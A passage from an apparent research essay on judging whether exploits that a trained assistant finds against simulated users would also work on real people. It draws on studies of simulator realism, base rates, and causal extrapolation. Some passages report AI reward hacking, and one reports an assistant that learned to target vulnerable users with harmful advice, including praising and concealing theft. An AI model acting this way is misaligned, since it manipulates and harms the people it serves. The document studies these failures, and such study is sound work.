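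Even at a perplexity of 4.95, a typical message of 20 tokens has a probability of 4.95^(−20), or about 1 in 80 trillion, so the probability of a whole message means little by itself. It is more useful to compare the simulated reply's perplexity with those of real replies to similar messages. If it is higher than 99 percent of them, people rarely write anything like the simulated reply.

With many exploits, though, each reply looks normal. "Great, please book it" is a likely reply from a customer, but it is suspicious that 60 of 100 simulated customers write it. To test this, one can have the fitted model reply 1,000 times to the assistant's message and 1,000 times to the control message, and count the bookings in each case. If the fitted model books 30 percent of the time after the assistant's message and 20 percent after the control, it predicts that the message would raise bookings among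 people by 10 percentage points.

The fitted model also needs information about the situation. When Zhou and colleagues trained a small model without descriptions of who was speaking and why, its perplexity rose by 13 percent overall and by 25 percent on role-playing tasks.

The model used to estimate how likely the response is must also be different from the one the policy exploited. If the policy found the exploit by training against UserLM, then UserLM will assign the response a high probability. A separate model trained on the same conversations may share the flaw. Because of covariate shift, a low average perplexity on ordinary conversations doesn't guarantee that the model's estimate for a strange message is accurate.

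### Comparing whole distributions

Simulated users can write plausible replies and still show the wrong mix of behaviors. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users of ChatGPT. They took 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, extracted each user's goal, and had every simulator pursue the same goals with another assistant. A language model then described how each user behaved, including how they made requests and gave feedback. A second model turned the descriptions into vectors, and an algorithm sorted these into 500 clusters of similar behavior.

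Let P(c) be the share of real conversations in cluster c and Q(c) the share of simulated ones. Two standard measures of the gap are:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(c) log(P(c)/Q(c))

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(c) log(Q(c)/P(c))

The first is large when simulated users rarely do things that people often do, and the second is large when they often do things that people rarely do. A third measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares each distribution with the average of the two, so it reflects both kinds of error.

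Suppose that after the notice about two rooms, 50 percent of real customers compare prices, 40 percent ask a question and 10 percent book, while the figures for simulated customers are 20, 20 and 60 percent. KL(Q‖P) is then about 0.75. The booking cluster contributes 1.08 and the other two terms are negative, so the divergence comes from simulated customers booking more often than real ones.

Mehri and colleagues estimated the gap expected by chance by matching each real conversation with one in which a different person had a similar goal. For coding, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between these two groups of people was 0.028. The closest simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a divergence from real people of 0.246, almost nine times as large. Gaps were generally larger for writing, where UserLM came closest at 0.411, though its training data overlapped with the test conversations.

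Mehri and colleagues also sorted the clusters by whether real or simulated conversations dominated them. The table shows the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding tasks.

| Group | Who shows the behavior | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Captured | Real and simulated users, about equally | Asking for alternatives, rejecting a proposed solution, pointing out errors |
| Missed | Mostly real users | Terse messages, commands, purely transactional exchanges |
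| Invented | Mostly simulated users | Excessive friendliness, thanks, formal pleasantries |

These groups help in judging whether an exploit would work on people. If the booking assistant raises its score by getting customers to thank it warmly, the response belongs to the invented group, and the exploit is more likely to be an artifact of the simulator. The missed group points to a different risk, because a trick that works only on terse, hurried people will never show up in training against a simulator that doesn't imitate them.

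The measured gap between simulated and real users depends heavily on how researchers describe the behavior. When Mehri and colleagues compared the raw conversations, every simulator seemed close to real users because the two sets of conversations shared topics and vocabulary. A small gap may only mean that the measure misses the relevant behavior. To check their clusters of behavior descriptions, they showed 15 people sets of three descriptions, two of them from the same cluster, and people picked the odd one out 86.7 percent of the time. So the clusters group similar descriptions, but the participants never checked the descriptions against the conversations.

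### Telling real replies from simulated ones

A discriminator is a person or program that tries to tell real behavior from simulated behavior. If half the examples are real, an accuracy of 50 percent means it can't tell them apart. For each simulator, Mehri and colleagues trained a simple classifier on vectors representing users' behavior. The classifiers' accuracy ranged from 90.9 to 99.6 percent.

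A result like that is weak evidence about any one exploit. The classifier may recognize simulated users by their constant thanks, even if they respond realistically to a scarcity notice. It is more useful to give the classifier replies to the exploit and replies to the control separately. If it distinguishes simulated users from people much better on the exploit replies, the exploit is producing behavior that people don't show. This test requires real people's replies to the exploit, or at least to something very similar.

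Some researchers now train simulators to pass this test. Wang and colleagues showed a judge model a person's earlier messages and two possible next messages, one real and one simulated. The judge gave a score s from 1 (the real message seemed more likely to be the person's own) to 7 (the simulated one did). The simulator's reward was (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6. They capped the score at 5 because, in early experiments, the simulator had learned to seem more human to the judge than the real person did, which they regard as a form of reward hacking.

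They then gave 360 people a similar choice. In chats with AI systems, people picked the simulated message over the real one 57 percent of the time, with a margin of error of 5 points. For Reddit discussions, the figure was 50 percent. People would also pick a perfect imitation 50 percent of the time, so the chat result suggests that the simulator's messages matched people's idea of a human message better than real messages did.

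That is impressive, but it doesn't show that the simulator would respond to an exploit as a person would. The participants judged single replies in ordinary conversations, where nobody had optimized the preceding message to cause a strange response. They also weren't especially good judges, since a language model matched or beat their accuracy in most conditions. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the simulator's reasoning resembles human reasoning.

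### The rule of three

A search often finds no one who responded as the simulated users did. Drug researchers face the same problem when nobody in a trial has a certain side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains that the drug may still cause the side effect, but the result limits how common it can be.

The earlier calculation for 10,000 recorded turns works for any number of independent observations, n. If p is the true rate, setting (1 − p)^n to 5 percent and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. If there are no cases in n observations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, but *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating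 safety signals* reports that it appeared in the medical literature as early as 1975 and that its origin is unknown.

If developers search 3,000 conversations and find no customer who responded like the simulated ones, the true rate could still be 3 in 3,000, or 0.1 percent. In a service with a billion users, that is a million people. If the developers searched 1.5 million conversations, as many as Sharma and colleagues did, and still found none, the number could still be 2,000 people.

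The million is an upper limit, and the true number may be zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug regulators use the rule to assign frequencies to some side effects that never appeared in trials. This can make those side effects look more common than they are.

The limit also depends on an accurate count. If only 60 of the 3,000 conversations contained a low-stock notice, n is 60 and the limit is 5 percent. If the 3,000 conversations came from 1,000 people, it's safer to set n to 1,000, because one person's conversations resemble each other. If the search would have caught only half of the cases, the limit doubles. The limit for any subgroup depends on how many of its members were in the records.

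### Policies that target a vulnerable minority

The experiments by Williams and colleagues show why it is dangerous to set a cutoff and ignore any simulated response that fewer than, say, 5 percent of people have.

The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, to act as a kind of therapist. Each simulated user described a problem such as gambling, smoking or theft, and the assistant also received notes about the user's background. The messages and notes were written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The notes implied that some users were vulnerable, meaning gullible or too dependent on the assistant, and that the others could make their own decisions. Another copy of Llama played the user and rated the assistant's reply. Its instructions for playing vulnerable users led it to give high ratings when the assistant encouraged the harmful habit.

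In each round, Williams and colleagues trained the assistant on the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad ones. They continued until the ratings stopped rising. The assistant learned to encourage vulnerable users and to give everyone else sensible advice. It learned this even when only 2 percent of the users were vulnerable, and the effect showed little sign of fading at that level. In one conversation with a trained model, a pharmacist who gambled was thinking of taking medicine from work to sell. The assistant called the plan clever and gave advice on keeping it hidden.

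The assistant could pick out vulnerable users without being told they were gullible. In one variation, half of the users were vulnerable, and the notes differed only in the user's favorite color, which was red for vulnerable users and blue for the rest. The assistant learned the harmful behavior faster than before. In another variation, both groups started with identical messages, so the assistant had to work out from the conversation which users were vulnerable. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 percent of those with other users.

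Standard safety tests for flattery and toxic language didn't reveal the problem. With 2 percent of users vulnerable, the trained assistant scored about the same as the untrained one. Adding safety examples, up to 75 percent of the training data, didn't reduce the harm much. Filtering out conversations that a judge model rated harmful worked better in some settings. But in the task with the failed booking tool, the assistant stopped lying about the bookings and started talking users out of making them.

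A cutoff of 5 percent would have excluded both the vulnerable users and the exploit. Sampling would often miss them too. A random set of 50 conversations has a 36 percent chance of including no one from a group that makes up 2 percent of users, which would be 20 million people out of a billion. Comparing whole distributions wouldn't help much either. If 2 percent of simulated users showed a behavior that no real user did, and the rest matched people perfectly, the Jensen–Shannon divergence would be about 0.01 or less, well below the 0.028 that Mehri and colleagues measured between two groups of real people.

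The remedy is again to condition the rate, this time on whatever the policy responds to. If the assistant treats users who mention a recent loss differently from other users, the relevant rate is how often those who mention a loss respond as the simulated user does.

Much of this study rests on simulation alone. Williams and colleagues chose the 2 percent figure rather than measuring it in a population. The vulnerable users were vulnerable because a prompt made them so, and few real people come with a written description that calls them gullible. The link between favorite color and vulnerability was arbitrary. In another task, users who took harmful advice always had a good experience afterward, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. A language model judged how harmful most of the replies were, and no real users took part.

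The trained model found a small group of simulated users who rewarded bad advice, and it treated them differently from the rest. The model learned this behavior even if those users were unrealistic. Williams and colleagues argue that this targeting matters as long as some small fraction of real people would also reward such advice.

There is some evidence that people would respond this way. In a sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations with Claude, Sharma and colleagues found that those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. The exception was conversations in which users showed signs of having acted against their values, often by expressing regret. Those received a thumbs-up less often than average. Users chose whether to give a rating, each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated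 better advice. These findings make the simulated user's ratings more believable, but they don't show how many people would rate the same way.

### Messages that no person has seen

Even a log of ten million conversations contains no relevant observations for a message that nobody has seen, such as the bracketed tag, so the rule of three gives no limit.

Recorded replies stop applying even after small changes. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) shows this with people who use AI systems to write software. For example, a recorded complaint that the assistant saved a change too early makes no sense if a new assistant doesn't do that. Kim and colleagues tested several ways of turning 89 recorded sessions into simulated users, including one that used a script of the person's actual messages. When the new assistant did something the script didn't cover, this simulated user mostly accepted it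 or told the assistant to carry on. At least one such passive reply appeared in 96 percent of its sessions.

Their own system infers what the person wanted and what would make them object. To test it, they ran one assistant that repeated the actions the person had objected to and another that avoided them. The second assistant should do better if the simulated user reacts to what happens. It won 66 percent of the comparisons when their system simulated the user, and between 51 and 56 percent with three other simulators, which was not significantly better than chance. This is progress, but the test used actions that the person had already reacted to, and a phrase nobody has seen before is much further from those recorded reactions.

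People usually ignore meaningless text, so a reasonable first guess is that an exploit that looks like gibberish, such as the bracketed tag, is probably an artifact. Novelty alone is weaker evidence of an artifact, because an optimizer can find new ways to influence people as well as new ways to confuse a simulation.

The best substitute is data on how people respond to the most similar thing they have seen. For the tag, that might be an official-looking confirmation message. A booking site may well know how its customers respond to those. But the comparison is valid only if the simulated customers also respond to the tag because it looks official. If they are instead continuing a pattern from support transcripts, how often people respond to confirmation messages is irrelevant.

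### Common responses with a different cause

A response can also be common among people and still be an artifact. People often write "I'm fine", so a record search would find many examples and a fitted model would give it a high probability. But the models that Zhou and colleagues trained in *ODYSSIM* gave such replies because the judge's scoring favored them. Real users also often give passive replies, such as telling an assistant to carry on, but the simulated user in the study by Kim and colleagues gave them because its script had run out.

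The same could happen with the scarcity notice. Suppose 31 percent of customers book after reading it and 20 percent book without it, in both the real and simulated groups. Real customers may book because they are afraid of losing the room, while simulated ones may book because the phrase "only two left" often comes just before a purchase in their model's training text.

If the rates agree, the cause hardly matters for this exact notice shown to similar customers. The developers know what the notice does to people and can decide whether to allow it. But the policy will keep changing. It may next write that 200 rooms are left, or put "only two left" in a sentence about parking spaces. The simulated customers might still book at the higher rate when real ones wouldn't, and the developers couldn't tell this from the earlier agreement.

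Nor does a difference in rates prove that the causes differ, since the simulated customers may be exaggerating a human tendency.

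## Checking whether the response has a human cause

To run a mechanism-based test, researchers first name the human tendency the exploit would have to rely on, such as fear of losing a scarce room or trust in official-looking messages. They also list what strengthens and weakens that tendency in people. If nobody can think of a human tendency that fits, that is only weak evidence that the exploit is an artifact of the simulation, because psychologists haven't described everything that sways people.

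It helps to write down the predictions before running the simulation. Otherwise, it is easy to come up with a human explanation for whatever the simulated customers do.

### Changing the message and the customer

The table gives invented results for two groups of simulated customers. The groups respond equally strongly to the original sentence, but one responds to scarcity and the other to the words "only" and "left".

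| Version | Extra bookings if scarcity is the cause | Extra bookings if the wording is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| "Only two rooms left" | 40 points | 40 points |
| "Only 20 rooms left" | 15 points | 38 points |
| "Only 200 rooms left" | 1 point | 37 points |
| "Just a couple of rooms remain" | 38 points | 6 points |
| "Only two parking spaces left", to a customer without a car | 2 points | 36 points |
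| "Only two rooms left", to a customer who can travel any week | 12 points | 40 points |

Changing the number of rooms is a dose test, and the shape of the curve matters more than its height. A simulation that exaggerates may start with an effect of 40 points where people start at 8, but both effects should fade as the number of rooms grows. A flat curve can mislead if the response is already at its maximum. If every simulated customer books at both two rooms and 20, you can't tell whether the larger number weakened the urge to book. Making the hotel less attractive lowers the booking rate to the middle of the range, where a change in either direction would be visible.

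Simulating the customer who can travel any week tests a moderator, a factor that changes the size of an effect. Such tests need more conversations than the original comparison because they compare two effects, each with its own error. With 100 conversations in each group, an effect of 40 points has a standard error of about 6, as before, but the difference between two such effects has a standard error of about 9. A moderator that halves the effect would be barely detectable. With 400 conversations in each group, the standard error of the difference falls to about 4.5.

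"Just a couple of rooms remain" keeps the meaning but changes the words, while the sentence about parking spaces keeps the words but changes the meaning. If the effect persists with the parking sentence and disappears with the reworded one, the simulated customers aren't responding to scarcity. But rewording can change a language model's choices for reasons unrelated to the exploit. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had three models compare pairs of options in both orders. The order alone changed the choice in 30 percent of cases for GPT-4o mini, 56 percent for Llama 3.3 and 66 percent for Qwen 2.5. Anyone who rewords the exploit should reword the control in the same way and try several wordings of each.

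### Following the steps before the choice

Real customers who fear losing a room might stop comparing hotels but still check the price. If simulated customers book without seeing a price, the cause is probably something other than that fear.

An ordinary chat reveals few of these steps, so Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, used a game that records them. An earlier team had designed it to study how people respond to nudges, which are changes in how options are presented that steer a choice without removing any option. The player picks one of several baskets, which hold different numbers of each prize. If the prizes are worth 19 and 11 points, a basket with four of the first and five of the second is worth 4 × 19 + 5 × 11 = 131 points. The numbers of prizes are hidden at first, and the player usually gives up 2 points to uncover each one. Cherep and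 colleagues turned the game into text, had eight language models play it, and compared the results with the earlier team's human data.

In one version, the game offered players a default basket, always the one with the most prizes in total, which they could accept or decline before looking at anything. People chose that basket 51 percent of the time without the offer and 88 percent with it. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini chose it at close to the human rate without the offer and about 100 percent of the time with it. If the models' rate without the offer was exactly 51 percent, the transfer ratio is 37/49, or about 0.76.

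That looks like an exaggerated human tendency, but it didn't hurt those three models' scores. They earned about 180 points per round when offered the default, compared with 175 for people, a difference that could be chance. People earned 161 without the default. A player who knows the default is usually good has a sensible reason to take it every time.

Gemini 1.5 Pro's final choices were closer to people's, with the default basket chosen about 90 percent of the time. But unless its prompt included examples of human games, it always declined the offer at the start, then played on and usually chose that basket. It would have ranked among the best imitations of people in a test that compared only how often each final choice was made.

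In another version, the game recommended one of six baskets and uncovered its largest number for free. When the suggestion came at the start, people took it 37 percent of the time, while the models' rates ranged from 62 percent for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 99 percent for Claude 3 Haiku. When the game waited until the player had chosen a basket and then suggested an extra one, people's rate barely changed, at 34 percent, but Gemini 1.5 Flash dropped to 13 percent and o3-mini to 15 percent. The models' higher rates at the start could be an exaggerated human response, but exaggeration alone wouldn't explain why these two models went from above the human rate to below it.

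The clearest sign of a different process came from a nudge in one version of the game. Uncovering a number normally took 3 points, but this version lowered that to 1 point for a randomly chosen prize. Sometimes the prize was worth so little that the information wasn't worth even 1 point. Overall, people looked at the 1-point information first 81 percent of the time, up from 58 percent without the reduction. They did this much less often when the information wasn't worth the point, and in those cases every model did it more often than people did.

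Cherep and colleagues call all the models hypersensitive to this nudge, but across all rounds most of them used the cheap information first less often than people did. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini did so more often, so "hypersensitive" fits the other models only when the information had little value. Their main problem was that they didn't adjust their response to the information's value as people did.

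The models also gathered information in unusual ways without a nudge. In the default version, GPT-3.5 Turbo almost always picked a basket without uncovering anything. GPT-4o mini uncovered a lot of cells, often in multiples of five, as if working through whole rows or columns. To compare each model with people, Cherep and colleagues calculated, for each number of cells, the share of rounds in which a player uncovered that many or fewer. They then took the largest gap between the model's share and the human share, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. In the game with suggestions, the gap was 0.98 for GPT-4o mini and 0.17 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the latter could be due to chance. But Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted early suggestions significantly more often than people did.

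Showing the models 12 human games made some of them gather information more like people do, but the models were still oversensitive to nudges. A simulated user can therefore gather information more like a person and still respond unrealistically to the exploit.

One result does favor a shared cause. The earlier team calculated which numbers the game should uncover for free, using a model that assumes people make the best trade-off between choosing well and looking at few numbers. People earned 163 points when the game uncovered numbers at random, 170 when it included the most extreme ones, and 174 when it included the ones this model picked. Four of the eight language models improved in the same order. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, because useful information should help any player who can add up points.

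All eight models are old, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o3-mini, which came out in January 2025. They also played the game for themselves instead of simulating a human user. So their percentages shouldn't be used to predict how a current simulated user would behave, but the same tests are easy to run on one.

### When two conditions act together

A stricter test is whether one condition changes the effect of another as it does in people. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, January 2026) tested this with mental load, the effort of keeping several things in mind. In the study, 1,648 people each made a decision during a chat with a bot. Some first answered easy questions, such as whether they liked pop music. Others first compared four musical artists, each described by reference to earlier ones, and had to remember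 the details of the last. The second group rated their conversation as much more demanding.

Pilli and Nallur measured two biases: the framing effect, in which the description of the options changes the choice, and status quo bias, a preference for whatever is already in place. They then gave language models the participants' demographic details and conversations, and asked the models to make the same decisions. The table shows the size of the bias after the easy and the demanding conversation for four of the six problems. Sizes are given as Cohen's h, which measures the difference between two proportions; 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

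| Decision | People | GPT-4.1, asked to be a participant | GPT-4.1, told to be highly biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safe or risky plan (framing) | 0.21 → 0.73 | 1.77 → 2.45 | 0.69 → 0.81 |
| Public transit or car (framing) | 0.23 → 0.57 | 2.22 → 1.98 | 0.35 → 0.74 |
| Safety budget (status quo) | 0.78 → 0.79 | 1.50 → 0.89 | 2.78 → 2.78 |
| Investment (status quo) | 0.08 → 0.04 | 0.15 → 0.01 | 2.77 → 2.76 |

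In people, the demanding conversation strengthened two of the three framing effects and left status quo bias about the same. The paper's summary reports that the models reproduced these interactions, but the detailed results are much less convincing. With the simpler instruction, the demanding conversation made GPT-4.1 more biased in the decision about a risky plan, as it did people, but slightly less biased in the transit decision. It also weakened the model's status quo bias in the budget decision, where people's bias hardly changed.

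Pilli and Nallur ranked the six problems by how much load changed the bias, once for people and once for each model, and correlated the rankings. The best match was GPT-4.1 when they told it to be highly biased, with a correlation of 0.77 and a p-value of 0.07. They had tested seven models with three instructions each, so the best of the 21 correlations could easily be this high by chance. GPT-5, a newer model, had a correlation of −0.77 with the simplest instruction, which means that the problems that ranked high for people tended to rank low for GPT-5.

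The instruction to be biased also created biases that people didn't have. GPT-4.1 showed an enormous status quo bias in the investment decision, where people showed almost none. If a simulated user's prompt lists human weaknesses, an exploit may work only because of that list, so researchers should rerun the exploit without the list.

Pilli and Nallur also ran removal tests. When they kept the instructions to remember details but cut the arithmetic, GPT-4.1 mini's correlation with people reached 0.77, again with a p-value of 0.07. When they kept only the arithmetic, the correlation was close to zero. These results would fit the human explanation, in which holding things in memory leaves less capacity for the decision. But when they replaced the participants' replies with random text, the models predicted individual choices almost as well as before, so they seem to have relied mostly on the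 bot's side of the conversation. For people, load depends on the effort they make, so one would expect a struggling person's replies to matter.

### Repeating published findings

A language model's training data may include descriptions of the bias the model appears to show. The decision about a risky plan, for example, is a version of a problem that psychologists published in 1981 and many books and papers have repeated since. Pilli and Nallur acknowledge that the models may be matching patterns from such texts. They collected their human data in 2025, after the models' training data ended, so the models can't have memorized these answers, but they could still have learned how people usually respond.

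The same objection applies to tests with moderators. In a companion paper, *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) argue that reproducing a bias on the surface is not enough, and that a simulation should also respond to context as people do. That is a better standard, but textbooks describe the effects of context too, so a model could have learned from them that scarcity matters less to people with flexible plans.

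To help check this, researchers can rewrite the task, keeping the structure of the exploit but replacing everything the model might recognize. The two hotel rooms could become the last two places on an invented ferry, described without the usual sales phrases. If the effect falls from 40 points to 3, the simulated customers were probably relying on familiar wording or a familiar situation. If it stays near 40, the model isn't just repeating a memorized passage.

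Even if the effect survives, that doesn't prove it has a human cause. The model may have learned a general rule that people hurry when supplies run low, and it may apply that rule to ferries as readily as to hotels. The rule can predict people's behavior quite well in ordinary cases, but it becomes dangerous when a policy finds cases where people don't follow the rule, such as when a notice is so obviously false that customers laugh at it.

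Moderators that researchers haven't yet studied are therefore especially useful. A team could use the simulation to predict how the ferry notice would affect people who have already packed, then ask a few hundred people to make the same hypothetical choice. If the predictions hold for several such variations, the model probably isn't just recalling published results. Human findings published after the model's training data ends can provide the same check without the team having to pay for a new study.

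### Reading the model's internal features

With an open-weight model, researchers can look for the cause inside the network. They might find one pattern of activity that appears when the model reads about scarcity and another that appears near the end of support chats. If suppressing the scarcity pattern removes the effect of the notice, the simulated customers are probably responding to scarcity. If only suppressing the other pattern removes it, the model is probably continuing a familiar kind of text.

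Researchers can easily find the wrong pattern. Huang and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to detect when a model was in a biased state. Their first probes were more than 99 percent accurate, but the unbiased prompts all began with an instruction to think carefully, and the probes had learned to detect that instruction. The researchers then gave both sets of prompts the same structure and changed only whether the text encouraged or discouraged the bias. Accuracy averaged 97.8 percent. But the two sets still gave opposite advice, such as that earlier examples are or aren't a reliable guide, so the probes may have been detecting the advice rather than a bias.

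Changing the activity gives better evidence of a cause than reading it does, provided there is a control. When Huang and colleagues subtracted the patterns they had learned, biased responses fell by 26 to 32 percent. But subtracting random patterns also reduced bias, and the learned patterns did only 1.6 percent better. Without that control, the learned patterns would have seemed to be the cause of the bias.

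Probes trained on Llama also did no better than guessing on Qwen, and vice versa. So we can't assume that a pattern found in one simulated user exists in another, let alone in people. Internal features can show what the simulation responds to, but we need human evidence to tell whether people respond to the same thing.

### The extrapolator's circle

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they use animals to test whether a chemical causes cancer in people. They need to know that the animal resembles people in the ways that matter. But if they already knew how the chemical acts in people, they wouldn't need the animal. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries*, which Trott reviews in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*.

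Circularity is a serious objection to mechanism-based tests of simulated users. To know that simulated customers hurry for the same reason as real ones, we apparently need to know why real customers hurry. If we knew that, we could predict how they would respond to the notice without the simulation.

Steel's answer is comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the steps by which the cause produces the effect in the animal. They then compare people and animals only at the steps where an important difference is likely to appear. This requires some knowledge of how the process works in people, but not of every step.

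His main example is aflatoxin, a poison produced by mold. It causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice, so researchers had to decide which animal was the better guide to its effect on people. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many also had hepatitis B, which causes the disease too. Researchers couldn't ethically test the poison on people, so they compared how the three species process it. The early stage was similar in all of them. At a later stage, mice made the poison harmless very effectively, while rats and people did not. Further laboratory tests on human cells showed DNA damage like that in rats. This made the rat the better model, although nobody had traced the whole process in a living person.

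The most useful step to compare is a late one that every route from cause to effect must pass through. Khosrowi (2019) explains in *Extrapolation of causal effects* that if the cause also changes that step in people, any earlier differences weren't large enough to prevent that change.

For the notice about two rooms, such a step might be the belief that the room may soon be gone. Researchers can show people the notice and ask how likely the room is to still be available tomorrow, without anyone having to book. If the notice doesn't change people's answers, it isn't producing that belief, and an effect that depends on the belief won't carry over. If it does change them, scarcity remains a possible explanation. But the notice could also work without changing this belief, such as by making customers feel pressured by the assistant, and this comparison would miss that. Finding a step that every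 route shares is much harder in psychology than in chemistry.

Khosrowi raises a further difficulty. The aflatoxin researchers were explaining something that had already happened, since people had been exposed and some had cancer. Khosrowi contrasts this with predicting the effect of something the target population has never experienced. If an aid program has never handed out mosquito nets in a region, no local records can show whether people will hang them over their beds or use them for fishing. Likewise, there are no records of how people respond to an exploit that no person has seen, so process tracing is hardest in the same cases where frequency-based tests have no records to search.

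Khosrowi suggests asking people what they would do, or asking others who know them well. The answers can be unreliable, since people may misjudge themselves or have reasons to mislead. Still, a few interviews could reveal that customers take the bracketed tag for a software error, which more work on the simulation would not show. Researchers can also test a single step without running the whole exploit, as they might test whether the insecticide on a bed net kills local mosquitoes.

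### What it means for two populations to differ

Khosrowi's account of how populations differ also gives a more exact version of the distinction between exaggeration and artifact. In a simple case, the effect of the notice on a customer is:

effect = b + g × W

Here, W is how badly the customer needs a room on those dates, b is the effect on someone with no particular need, and g is how much each extra unit of need adds to that effect. Suppose b is 0 and g is 5 in the simulation, where the average customer has a need of 8. The notice then adds 40 points to bookings.

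Real customers might have the same b and g but an average need of only 1.6, or the same average need of 8 but a g of 1. Either way, the effect is 8 points, so the simulation exaggerates a human tendency, with a transfer ratio of 0.2. The two cases require different fixes, though. In the first, the developers should simulate less desperate customers. In the second, changing the customers' needs would only hide the problem with g, and the model itself has to become less reactive.

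In people, g can even be negative, since those who most need a room may also be the most suspicious of a pushy notice. A moderator test would detect this if it included human data.

An artifact is a more basic mismatch, because the simulated response has different causes from the human one. When simulated customers are merely continuing a sales script, their needs don't affect their response, so adjusting those needs to match the real population can't correct it.

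### Why one kind of evidence is rarely enough

If mechanism-based tests depend on human evidence, and frequency-based tests can't identify a cause, it seems natural to use both. Russo and Williamson (2007) argue for this in general in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*. In the later version, *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, Williamson (2019) argues that showing that one thing causes another in medicine normally requires establishing both that they are correlated and that some mechanism can account for the correlation. Williamson acknowledges that this conflicts with evidence-based medicine as doctors now practice it, but argues that it better explains how people discover causes.

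Wilde and Parkkinen (2019) explain in *Extrapolation and the Russo–Williamson thesis* that evidence of a correlation and evidence of a mechanism each cover a weakness of the other. A correlation may not be due to the supposed cause. For example, hotels with low-stock notices may get more bookings because they are popular, not because of the notices. Evidence of a mechanism makes it less likely that we mistake such a correlation for an effect.

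A mechanism may exist and make no difference overall. The notice might make customers afraid of losing the room, which adds 10 points to bookings, but also make them distrust the assistant, which takes 10 points away. A researcher who asked only about fear would find it and wrongly predict more bookings. They would have to count actual bookings to see that the two effects cancel out.

Evidence of frequency and evidence of mechanism therefore conflict less than they first appear to, but this doesn't settle how much of each is enough. Wilde and Parkkinen read the thesis strictly, as requiring researchers to establish both the correlation and the mechanism. Few exploits would meet that standard before deployment.

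Medicine often doesn't require a known mechanism. The International Agency for Research on Cancer classified processed meat as a cause of cancer based on human studies, without separately establishing how it acts. One possible defense is that studies this large and consistent already rule out other explanations. Similarly, if a booking site's randomized test showed that a notice increased bookings, the site wouldn't need a psychological theory to conclude that the notice works.

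The agency also classified benzo[a]pyrene, a chemical in coal tar and tobacco smoke, as a human carcinogen without sufficient evidence from cancer studies in people. It relied on experiments in which the chemical caused tumors in many animal species, including mice, rats, monkeys and ducks, and on evidence about the mechanism, some of it from people. Wilde and Parkkinen argue that this still fits the thesis, because the mechanism justified extending the correlation from animals to people. An exploit tested only on simulated users would need a similar argument. Researchers would have to show the effect in the simulation and then find evidence in people for the steps that produce it. A single simulated user is a much weaker basis for that argument than experiments on many species.

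Pérez González and Iranzo García (2021) argue in *Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation* that evidence of mechanisms is occasionally helpful but not indispensable for carrying a result from one population to another. Julian Reiss thinks researchers reason better when they start with the population they care about and ask what evidence bears on it, rather than starting with a result and asking whether it transfers. For the booking assistant, that would mean starting with the real customers and treating the simulation as one piece of evidence among several. This avoids giving the simulation too much weight merely because it produced the exploit. For a new exploit, though, the simulation may be almost the only evidence available, and someone still has to decide how much weight to give it.

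Wilde and Parkkinen point out that a claim about the size of an effect requires a closer match between mechanisms than a claim that the effect exists. Evidence that both real and simulated customers fear losing the room may be enough to predict that the notice will raise bookings, if nothing cancels the effect, but not to predict whether they will rise by 2 percentage points or 30.

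## Measuring how far the simulation exaggerates

Even if real and simulated customers seem to hurry for the same reason, the developers need to know how much weaker the human response is. They could measure this directly with a new experiment, but they can often get a rough estimate from published studies first.

### Finding a comparable human effect

Suppose a published experiment found that the notice "only a few tickets left" raised purchases on a concert site by 4 percentage points. Dividing this by the 40-point increase in simulated hotel bookings gives a transfer ratio of 0.1. But the two effects may differ for reasons other than exaggeration.

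| What should match | Concert experiment | Hotel simulation | How a mismatch misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Buying a ticket | Booking a room | A concert is harder to replace than a room |
| Control | A notice that many tickets are left | No notice | The control notice may itself discourage buying, which enlarges the human effect |
| Population | Everyone who visited the site | Customers who asked for a room | Many visitors never meant to buy, which shrinks the human effect |

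Changing the simulation is usually easier than adjusting the human result. The developers can have simulated users shop for concert tickets, with the same notice and control and a similar mix of visitors. If the simulated effect is then 12 points, the ratio is about 0.33, not 0.1. Applying that ratio to hotel rooms is still an assumption, but the ratio now compares people and simulated users under similar conditions.

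The simulation should match even trivial details of the format people saw, including the labels and order of the options. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabeling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's moral judgments.

Shrinking the simulated effect won't make it accurate if people reliably respond in the opposite direction, so the comparison should start with direction, then move to size. The human result has to be precise enough to show a direction. A human effect of 4 points with a margin of error of 6 could be positive or negative. With a margin of 2, the true effect is probably between 2 and 6 points. If the simulated effect was 12 points, the ratio of human to simulated effect is then between about 0.17 and 0.5, before counting any uncertainty in the simulated effect.

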